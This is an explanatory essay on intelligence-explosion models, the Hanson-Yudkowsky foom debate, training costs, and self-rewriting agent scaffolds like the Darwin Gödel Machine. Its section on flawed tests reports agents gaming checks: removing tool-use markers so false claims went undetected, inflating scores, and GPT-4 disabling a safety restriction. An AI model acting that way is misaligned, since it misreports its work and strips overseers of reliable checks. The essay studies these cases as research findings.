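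*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, models how fast and how far AI software would improve if AI fully took over AI research. The result depends on how much this speeds up progress at first, how large the returns to software research are, how far software is from its limits, and how much extra researchers working in parallel achieve. Earlier work by Eth and Davidson had argued that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Both papers relied heavily on the same estimates from 2024, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

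The return to research is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. A return of 1 means efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same hardware do twice as much research. If the return is above 1, the extra research more than doubles efficiency again, and progress speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues also allow for AI that does only part of the research. In their model, AI progress keeps accelerating without more people or compute if

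return to research × research gained per point of ability × points gained from efficiency > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many tests. They assume that research effort and efficiency have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points to the index. The product is therefore above 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by more than

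1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or 15%

They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If the whole increase came from those 16 points, each point added

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.09, or 9%

This is below 15%, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On these numbers the loop has a strength of about 0.56, so AI contributes to its own improvement but not enough for progress to accelerate by itself. For that, research productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

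The 15% depends heavily on the return to research, however. The paper lists estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. Keeping the paper's other figures the same gives very different thresholds:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
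| 3 times (used in the paper) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. That estimate covers every stage of building a model, while the lower three cover only the first and largest stage of training. Research effort may also have grown faster recently than the paper assumes, which would reduce the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders don't know how much AI companies spend on each part of their research, so they can't calculate the return with any confidence.

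In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They were least certain about the effect of better AI on the speed of algorithmic progress. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### When compute runs short

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI multiplied the amount of thinking by 100 but the number of chips stayed the same, the result would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If *L* is research labour and *E* is compute for experiments, and both count equally, research output is

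R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If *L* and *E* both start at 1 and *L* rises to 100, output rises to:

| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

When σ is below 1, extra labour can't raise output past a certain limit. For σ = 0.5 the limit is 2, even with infinitely many AI researchers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimated σ, a measure of how easily labour can replace compute, for leading AI companies. Their main model suggested that labour could replace compute fairly easily. But when they allowed for the rising compute needed to run experiments on the largest models, σ was about 0. An explosion with existing chips is possible under the first result but unlikely under the second. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research compute, and they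 proposed experiments to get a better estimate.

Training compute could be a limit too. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a model's ability is

min(A, T) × T

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles the model's ability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 or 1,000 has no further effect. Their appendix cites evidence that many past improvements in algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. If so, better algorithms might bring little benefit until more chips arrive.

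AI may also be much better at some parts of the work than others. Suppose training has two necessary steps with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and overall efficiency is

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both start at 2, then *A* is 1. If AI improves only the second step, *A* can never reach 2, even if that step comes to require almost no resources. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Someone who saw only its start could easily mistake it for an explosion.

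A later model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates gains that let the same chips do more AI research from gains that let AI take over tasks only people could do. The second kind matters because more AI work can't fully make up for tasks that still need people. The model also accounts for duplicated work, so twice the research output can produce less than twice the speed of progress. It leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether they would prevent an intelligence explosion.

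The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, because adding more agents and compute to a problem also brings more loss and repetition. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how large the losses are.

### Large systems and small programs

All these estimates concern companies with many researchers and enormous amounts of compute, or the field as a whole. Even if they showed that gains compound there, the same might not be true of a small program working alone.

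A company can use money from better AI to buy more chips and data, which help it improve the AI further. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this adds to the direct effect of AI on research. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.56, the company's progress accelerates if the loops through its income add more than 0.44, bringing the total above 1. The same AI on a fixed computer with no customers has only the direct loop, so its progress slows down. The loops through income also take longer, because somebody has to sell the product and build the data centres.

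A small program has the advantage that its experiments may need little time or computing power. It could test thousands of changes to a search routine overnight, while a company might wait months for a full-size training run. But small programs can also run out of improvements quickly. If a routine already runs at half its maximum possible speed, self-improvement can at most double its speed.

Improvements in AI also seem to help research more as AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This fits the idea of a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but it makes a weak start less promising, because early models added almost nothing to research and much more capable ones still appear to be below that threshold. Yampolskiy assumed that the seed would have to be the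 most intelligent general AI in existence, because otherwise people could use the more intelligent one instead.

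## Why the builder was expected to be small

Good thought of his ultraintelligent machine as a vast and expensive project, and Yudkowsky's 1999 plan called for a whole industry. The version that became famous has a much smaller builder. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* describes a small team whose "brain in a box in a basement" goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute.

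Pieced together from Yudkowsky's writings, the reasoning behind this picture goes like this:

1. People only have to build a program that can improve itself. Once it reaches that threshold, the program does the rest.
2. They lack insight into how thinking works, not programmers to write the code.
3. The program acquires its own knowledge, so nobody has to type it in.
4. The team can rent the hardware when the program is ready.
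5. A few able people with a modest budget are therefore enough.

Each of the first four steps in the argument removes a reason to hire people or raise money, so if one is wrong, the builder would need more people or money than expected.

### The plan that changed in 2000

Yudkowsky made *The Plan to Singularity* public on 1 January 2000. In the main text, he called for an industry, partly because he thought building a mind was too big a job for one project. He also wanted to finish by 2010 and doubted that a private effort could work that fast.

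The institute at the centre of this industry would still be small. Yudkowsky expected it to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, including publicists and a few researchers, once it had a major sponsor or grants. Volunteers would do much of the programming. He rejected venture capital partly because investors would probably insist on owning the design, which would leave him with ten paid developers instead of one and a thousand volunteers.

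He also guessed what the institute could do with different amounts of money, and warned that even the number of zeros was uncertain:

| Funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to set up a charity with no staff |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one of them Yudkowsky |
| About $10 million | Development teams, writers, offices and perhaps a minimal start on the seed AI |
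| About $100 million to $1 billion, or more | The whole project, possibly before the deadline |

Renting hardware for the few days of the final run might cost a couple of million dollars, about 2% of the lowest budget in the last row. He therefore treated research and programming as the main expense.

By April 2001, when he last modified the page, he had added a note replacing the industry with a private research team, a change he attributed to a better understanding of seed AI. He also dropped the open-source method in the note, but gave no new budget or staff size. The figures of a couple of dozen people and a couple of million dollars both come from the older text.

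The change was smaller than it looks, because the main text already said that a couple of dozen people could probably succeed with unlimited time. The note dropped the requirement for anyone else. Yudkowsky had become more confident in the second step of the argument above, that insight could replace a great deal of labour. By 2013 he was less particular about where this would happen, saying in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* that it didn't necessarily "have to be in MIRI's basement".

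### How much work the threshold saves

A seed AI saves its builders only the work that remains when it takes over its own improvement. If reaching superintelligence takes 1,000 units of work and the program takes over after 100, people do a tenth of the work. If it takes over after 900, they do nine-tenths, and a small team is not much better off than it would be without a seed.

Yudkowsky expected the sharp climb to come near human intelligence. He argued that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, so human-level intelligence should bring a jump in programming ability just when the program could use it to rewrite itself. Neanderthals never wrote programs, so the comparison is more an illustration than evidence. If he was right about the timing, the builders would still have to get the program most of the way to human level, with whatever help it could give them.

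Language models now write much of the code at AI companies, but by Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, they are still too weak for AI progress to accelerate by itself. If that is right, self-sustaining acceleration requires a more capable system than any that a couple of dozen people have built from scratch.

### A few insights or thousands of them

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, challenged the second and third steps in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden explosion in one AI's ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, gives Yudkowsky's definition as a local gain that takes weeks or hours instead of years or decades.

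Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools that are useful for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to keep improving them until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a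 large community of people who build and use them.

The size of the team needed to build a seed AI depends partly on whether it requires many small insights or a few large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that it requires 5,000 small insights and each researcher finds five a year. Ten researchers would need a hundred years, while two thousand who share their results would need six months. If it requires only three large insights, the ten might find them first.

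Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not fed back into his team strongly enough. He thought the most important factor was how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work, and that this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Building a better mouse doesn't make its inventor more intelligent, but a better AI is itself the inventor of the next one. This difference is real, but it applies only after the AI has become a good inventor. Until then its builders, like Engelbart, are making tools that don't feed back strongly into their own work.

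Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it. *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) argues that the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. Hanson accepted that if there are many large ones, and an AI built on the first can find the others faster than all other researchers together, it might go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world within weeks.

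Both of them looked for evidence in human minds:

| Evidence | What Yudkowsky took it to suggest | Hanson's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People dominate chimpanzees | A better brain design brings enormous gains | Language let people accumulate discoveries |
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Some general feature of the brain matters a great deal | Who has children with whom, skills that support one another, or brain chemistry |
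| People make systematic errors in reasoning | The design leaves much room for improvement | Errors may be the price of thinking fast and cheaply |
| Science brought progress in many different fields | A better way of thinking works almost everywhere | Science needed enough people in contact with one another |

Each of these facts fits both explanations, so they don't settle the matter. A change in the brain may have made language possible, and language may then have let people accumulate knowledge. If so, a small change in design had a huge effect, as Yudkowsky thought, and a large population needed a very long time to produce that effect, as Hanson thought.

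Hanson had a better argument from AI itself. Yudkowsky admired Lenat's program Eurisko more than any other AI system. But Lenat concluded from it that AI needed more knowledge rather than a better architecture, since the more a program knows, the faster it can learn. He went on to build CYC, a huge collection of facts and rules that people entered by hand. If Lenat was right, the third step fails and the team needs many people to enter knowledge. Hanson admitted, however, that CYC still didn't learn fast, even with so much in it.

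### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and had learned partly from expert games. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it was better than any human player.

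In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program became stronger when its builders discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead without buying specialized parts from a wider industry, which he thought Hanson's view ruled out. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, though AlphaGo Zero had not redesigned itself.

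He granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can practise against itself. The second point weakens his case considerably. The rules of Go fit on a page, and the program can always tell who has won. Nobody has a comparable simulator for running a hospital, so a program would have to learn that from records or experience.

Hanson replied that he had never doubted the value of simple, general tools. Sorting methods and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, had outperformed people at many tasks for decades. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, and he expected more. But programmers solve most problems by combining many simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any AI that could do everything in the economy. He suggested looking at how complex the broadest systems turn out to be rather than at one simple,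 narrow system.

Neither of them made much of the computing. Yudkowsky noted that the program used four TPUs, Google's specialized chips for neural networks, and that other companies might be unable to copy it because they could not get such chips. But four TPUs were enough only to play. DeepMind's paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), reports 4.9 million practice games in the three days of training, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is

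4,900,000 × 200 × 0.4 ≈ 390 million seconds of play

Three days is about 260,000 seconds, so roughly 1,500 games had to be in progress at any moment. The finished program fit on one machine, but training it took more hardware than a basement could hold.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that throughout the history of AI, general methods that use more and more computation have won in the end, "and by a large margin".

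In chess, most researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened twenty years later in Go, where programs also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that researchers had written to look for edges and simple shapes.

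Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose expert knowledge helps a program as much as four times the hardware would. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys four times the hardware after four years, and a general method can catch up. By then the expert program may be so full of special cases that it is hard to extend. Researchers keep making the mistake of relying on expert knowledge because it helps at first, and a research project usually ends before the general method overtakes the expert program.

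Sutton's argument supports part of the case for a small team. If a builder should put in only the methods for learning, the program can be short, and nobody has to type in what it knows. Sutton wanted AI that can "discover like we can", not AI that contains what people have discovered. But his argument also weakens the case just as much, because these short programs win only by using enormous amounts of computation. It also counts against Yudkowsky's 2002 design, which has many specialized parts that programmers would write by hand.

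Hanson had made a similar observation in 2011. He wrote that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously". He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast knowledge and computing resources, and only slightly to new architecture.

Language models are much closer than AlphaGo Zero to the broad systems that Hanson wanted to examine, and neither man predicted them well. The code that defines their networks is short, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but their knowledge comes from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, which fits Hanson's. Nobody entered that knowledge by hand, though, the way Lenat did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which also sounds like Hanson's view.

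Yudkowsky later wrote that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity such systems need and how fast they improve with more compute. He took this as a sign that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view had been. He also said he could now imagine a system reaching or passing human level without recursive self-improvement. A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is more critical, saying that he greatly overrated hard thinking about algorithms compared with simply getting more resources. The comment is closer to right about the size of the builder, because if a system improves mainly when its owners buy more chips, whoever can buy the most has the advantage.

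### What a large training run costs

Renting hardware is far easier than it was in 2000, and anyone with a credit card can hire a few chips by the hour. The difficulty is how many a leading model needs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the company xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which was among the largest published estimates for any model. Suppose one chip costs $2 an hour and completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

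| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per chip-hour | 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Chip-hours for the whole run | 5 × 10^26 ÷ 1.4 × 10^18 | about 350 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | 350 million × $2 | about $700 million |

At the same prices, Yudkowsky's couple of million dollars would pay for about 1/350 of the run. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because his money was for running a program that people had already designed, not for training a network from random numbers. But the programs that became powerful were trained, and training, which he left out, is now one of the largest costs.

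Companies spend much more than this on buildings and chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026), and Alphabet, Google's parent company, has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026).

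These sums cover warehouses as well as data centres, and much of the equipment will serve paying customers for years, so they are not the price of one AI. They do show the scale of spending a small team would be competing with if success depends on compute.

### Why a short program can be expensive

A program's length is a poor guide to the cost of finding it. Suppose a team has 300 ideas for a better learning method and tests each on a small network for $2,000. It then tries the best twenty on larger networks, at $500,000 each. The team has spent $10.6 million, and the result may be a single fifty-line change. Anyone who reads about the change can copy it without paying for the 299 ideas that failed.

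Small tests can also point to the wrong idea. In this invented example, method A starts with fewer errors, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts its error rate by only a tenth. The same increase cuts method B's by a fifth:

| Compute | Errors with method A | Errors with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 45% | 48% |
| 100 | 40.5% | 38.4% |
| 1,000 | 36.5% | 30.7% |

If method B proves better only when tested with 100 units of compute, a company with that much will discover this, but a team that has only 10 units will discard B. The small team may have had the right insight and been unable to recognize it, so insight and compute are harder to separate than the argument for a small builder assumes.

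A short program can need a lot of computation to run, as one that played perfect chess would. The rules for training AlphaGo Zero were also simple, but it had to play many games against itself to learn. Cleverer programmers could have reduced the number of games only by finding a method that learned more from each one.

### What a few people can still do

Such methods do turn up, often from small groups. The best example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which eight researchers presented in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017). They trained their larger model on eight chips in three and a half days, or 672 chip-hours, which would cost a couple of thousand dollars at a few dollars per chip-hour. The researchers worked at or with Google and built on years of published work by others, and it took much larger runs to show how far their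 design could go. But the decisive idea did not require an industry or a large computer.

Better methods also make older large training runs more affordable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2019. At that rate, a run that costs $700 million would cost $2 million after about six and a half years, or in under five if the price of computing also halved every two years. A small team could then match the old model, though the largest companies would have used the same methods to build better ones.

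The boldest reply is that a quite different method might need very little compute from the start. The human brain shows that intelligence can run on little energy. It uses about 20 watts, so twenty years of growing up take some 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a household uses in a year. But evolution took a very long time to produce that design, and nobody knows how to copy it.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new method may come but doubts that a small team would be the first to benefit from it, because new methods usually work first at massive scale and only later with little compute. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer's graphics chip, somebody with a much bigger cluster will have used the method to automate large parts of AI research. A small team could still build a superintelligence in a basement,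 but a large laboratory would do it earlier. This argument fails if the inventors keep the method secret and it needs so little compute that they never have to ask for more.

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a small group, or even one person, might build a seed AI if it was a simple system that depended on getting a few basic principles right. A system with many parts to tune and a lot of knowledge to load would probably need a larger project. He also imagined a mixed case, in which researchers around the world work for decades and a small group adds the last missing idea. That becomes more likely if most earlier work is public. AI companies now keep many details of their best models secret, which makes it harder for an outsider to add that last idea.

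Bostrom also distinguished the people who build a system from those who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction and plant operation. Scientists and engineers designed the bomb, but the United States government decided what to do with it.

Yudkowsky had worried about the same division in his plan. His nightmare was that the institute's board of directors would lose its nerve, or start to meddle with the design, when the seed AI was almost ready to run. He wanted the engineers to decide, so he proposed contracts that would let them all resign without penalty and take the open-source code with them. But he saw that they would then have to find at least one major funder, especially if they needed a supercomputer.

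## Programs that rewrite their own code with a language model

A few people with a modest budget can now build a program that rewrites itself, because a language model can do the programming. The program, called a scaffold, sends its own source code to the model with a prompt to improve it, then runs the edited version on a set of test problems. If the new version does well, later edits start from it. This is close to the cycle Yudkowsky described, except that most of these systems change only the scaffold and not the model.

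### Testing instead of proof

Nobody knows how to prove, as a Gödel machine must, that a change to an agent (a language model that uses tools through its scaffold) will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests, which sounds like an obvious improvement but may confuse the model in a setup it wasn't designed for. These systems therefore try each change and look at the score.

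Test scores are noisy, however. Suppose an agent solves 40% of problems in general, and the system makes 80 edits that have no effect. If it tests each version on 60 new problems, chance alone will typically move a score by about 6 percentage points, and the best of the 80 will probably score around 55%. Anyone who saw only that score would think the agent had improved a lot, but the same version would score about 40% if it were tested again on new problems.

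Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early system of this kind. They began with a short program called an improver. It takes a solution to some problem, asks a language model for better ones, and returns whichever scores highest. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

new improver = old improver(score for improvers, old improver)

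An improver's score is the average quality of the solutions it produces for other problems. With GPT-4, scores rose over the first one to three rounds on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy data. One improved improver also did better than the original on five problems that were new to it. On one of them, a standard logic problem, it scored 75.1%, up from the original's 21.2%.

With two weaker models, the same program made itself worse on average. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. Von Neumann suspected that there was a threshold below which self-modification degenerates. This looks like that threshold, but it depends on the model rather than on the program that rewrites itself. Zelikman and colleagues wrote that their system was not full recursive self-improvement, because it never altered the model.

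Gödel Agent (2024) could edit more of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that the agent used monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program in memory while the program is running. It could therefore also edit the code that made the edits. SICA (2025) had a single agent solve programming problems and edit its own code. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of a programming benchmark, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

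### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented system is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. Its main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. An agent receives a report and the project's code, and solves the task if its changes pass tests it can't see.

The DGM started with one simple agent. This had a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view, create or overwrite files, but only whole files. The DGM then went through this cycle 80 times:

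1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. If the new agent works, it joins the archive, even if it is worse than its parent.

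The archive protects the DGM from dead ends. An edit may lower the score at first but make a better one possible later, and a system that kept only its best version would throw it away. The DGM gives every agent in the archive some chance of becoming a parent, in proportion to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours good agents, and the second favours those that the DGM has rarely tried. For an archive with three agents, the formula gives:

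| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 25% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 68% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.02 | 6% |

Agent A is the best of the three, but the DGM has already built on it four times, so B is now the most likely parent.

The DGM raised its score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes it found were sensible and quite ordinary. It began viewing files by line number and replacing specific text instead of the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and had a model choose the best result. Two of the final agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, performed worse than their parents.

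A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, while testing one on 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost $5.

### Control runs

Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM with parts of it removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: each edit starts from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
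| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The third row matters most for the idea of a seed AI. In that run, the agents improved but the editor did not, and the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the full system's gain therefore came from ordinary search, and at most 11 points came from letting better agents make the edits.

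Those 11 points are probably not just luck. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while the version with a fixed editor scored 28.0%. But the full run on SWE-bench cost $22,000, and the run with a fixed editor cost about $10,000. With the same budget, the fixed editor could have tried more edits and might have closed some of the gap.

The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the editor improved. In the full DGM, 51.3% of the 80 new agents could, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. The DGM became better at changing itself without breaking, though o1 was still suggesting what to change.

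The low starting point also made large gains easier. When Anthropic released this version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 49% on the full SWE-bench Verified with a simple hand-written scaffold. That scaffold also had only two tools, but its editing tool could replace a piece of text. The DGM used a different selection of tasks, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but much of its improvement seems to have been catching up with a good hand-written scaffold.

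The improvements carried over to other models on SWE-bench. Replacing the starting scaffold with the final one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that the improvements were general, but the scaffold that the DGM developed on Polyglot hardly helped other models on that benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%.

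### Flawed tests and agents that exploit them

The DGM compared most of its agents on 60 SWE-bench tasks, all from two software projects, Django and Sphinx. The prompt for o1 included the official tests for the failed task, so its suggestions could in principle have leaked the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an OpenAI audit of the benchmark found that leading models had seen some of its tasks in training. The audit also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. These flaws seriously weaken any claim that a score of 50% means an agent can fix half of all bugs, though they matter less when comparing two scaffolds that use the same model and tasks.

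A self-improving system can also find flaws in a test that its designers missed, because it keeps changes that raise its score. In another experiment, the DGM had to stop Claude from claiming to have used a tool when it hadn't. The researchers marked each real use of a tool with special text and counted a false claim whenever that text appeared in Claude's writing. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. Claude could still make false claims, but the test could no longer detect them. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored lower, with 1.67 points out of 2.

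The Self-Taught Optimizer had done similar things. One of its solutions returned answers in an unexpected format and scored an "accuracy" of more than 1,000%. GPT-4 switched off a safety restriction in 0.42% of 10,000 attempts to improve the original program, usually with a comment about efficiency. Adding a warning to the code didn't reduce the rate.

These tricks were crude and people noticed them, but they still show why it matters who controls the test. A system that relies on scores will exploit flaws in any test when that is easier than doing the task well.

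### Choosing parents by their descendants

The DGM is built on the assumption that an agent good at fixing bugs will also produce good successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, from KAUST in Saudi Arabia, found that the two abilities often don't go together. Its system therefore rates an agent by its descendants' scores. The system is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, whose term "clade" means an ancestor and all its descendants.

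Suppose two agents each have three children, and the system tests every agent on 60 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent solves | 24 | 18 |
| Tasks its children solve | 20, 21, 19 | 26, 28, 30 |
| Children's average | 33% | 47% |

The DGM would be more than twice as likely to choose A as B, because A has the higher score and both have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually continue B's line, because that line keeps getting better. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine allows for luck by calculating which success rates are plausible for each clade given the results so far. It then picks one of those rates at random for each clade and continues the clade with the highest pick. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still has a chance of being continued.

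The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and outperformed earlier self-improving systems while using less processor time. It developed one agent with a small model, GPT-5-mini. When that agent ran on the larger GPT-5, it matched the best checked results of human-designed agents on a related benchmark.

The work also includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's potential could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that potential from a limited number of tests, so it still lacks the guarantee that a proof would give.

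Later systems changed other parts of the cycle. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer along with the programming agent. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the reviewer gives an extra opinion on each Polyglot exercise before the full test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes evolving the reviewer as important because most systems assume that one fixed test stays valid however good the agent becomes. But the reviewer can also get worse as it changes, and an agent might learn to please it, so the system still needs an outside check.

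*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports much higher scores than the DGM, with 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. The system used Qwen3.6, a model from 2026, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to the new method.

In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent reads records of earlier attempts at self-modification and uses them to guide the next one. If it has trouble reading long records, for example, it may write a tool for inspecting them. The search doesn't use benchmark scores, though the agent can still run local checks on its changes. Self-modification involves inspecting unfamiliar code, finding faults and checking repairs, and the idea is that these skills are useful for other programming too.

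### Improving the method of improvement

In the DGM, people wrote the instructions o1 follows to look for improvements, and the agents can't edit them. These instructions are about programming, so they are of little use for other work. Also, an agent that became better at writing poetry would not become better at editing code, so its improvement would not help it find the next one.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up to the DGM, made the improvement procedure editable as well. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. The researchers tried this on two new kinds of work. One was predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median test scores from five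 runs:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
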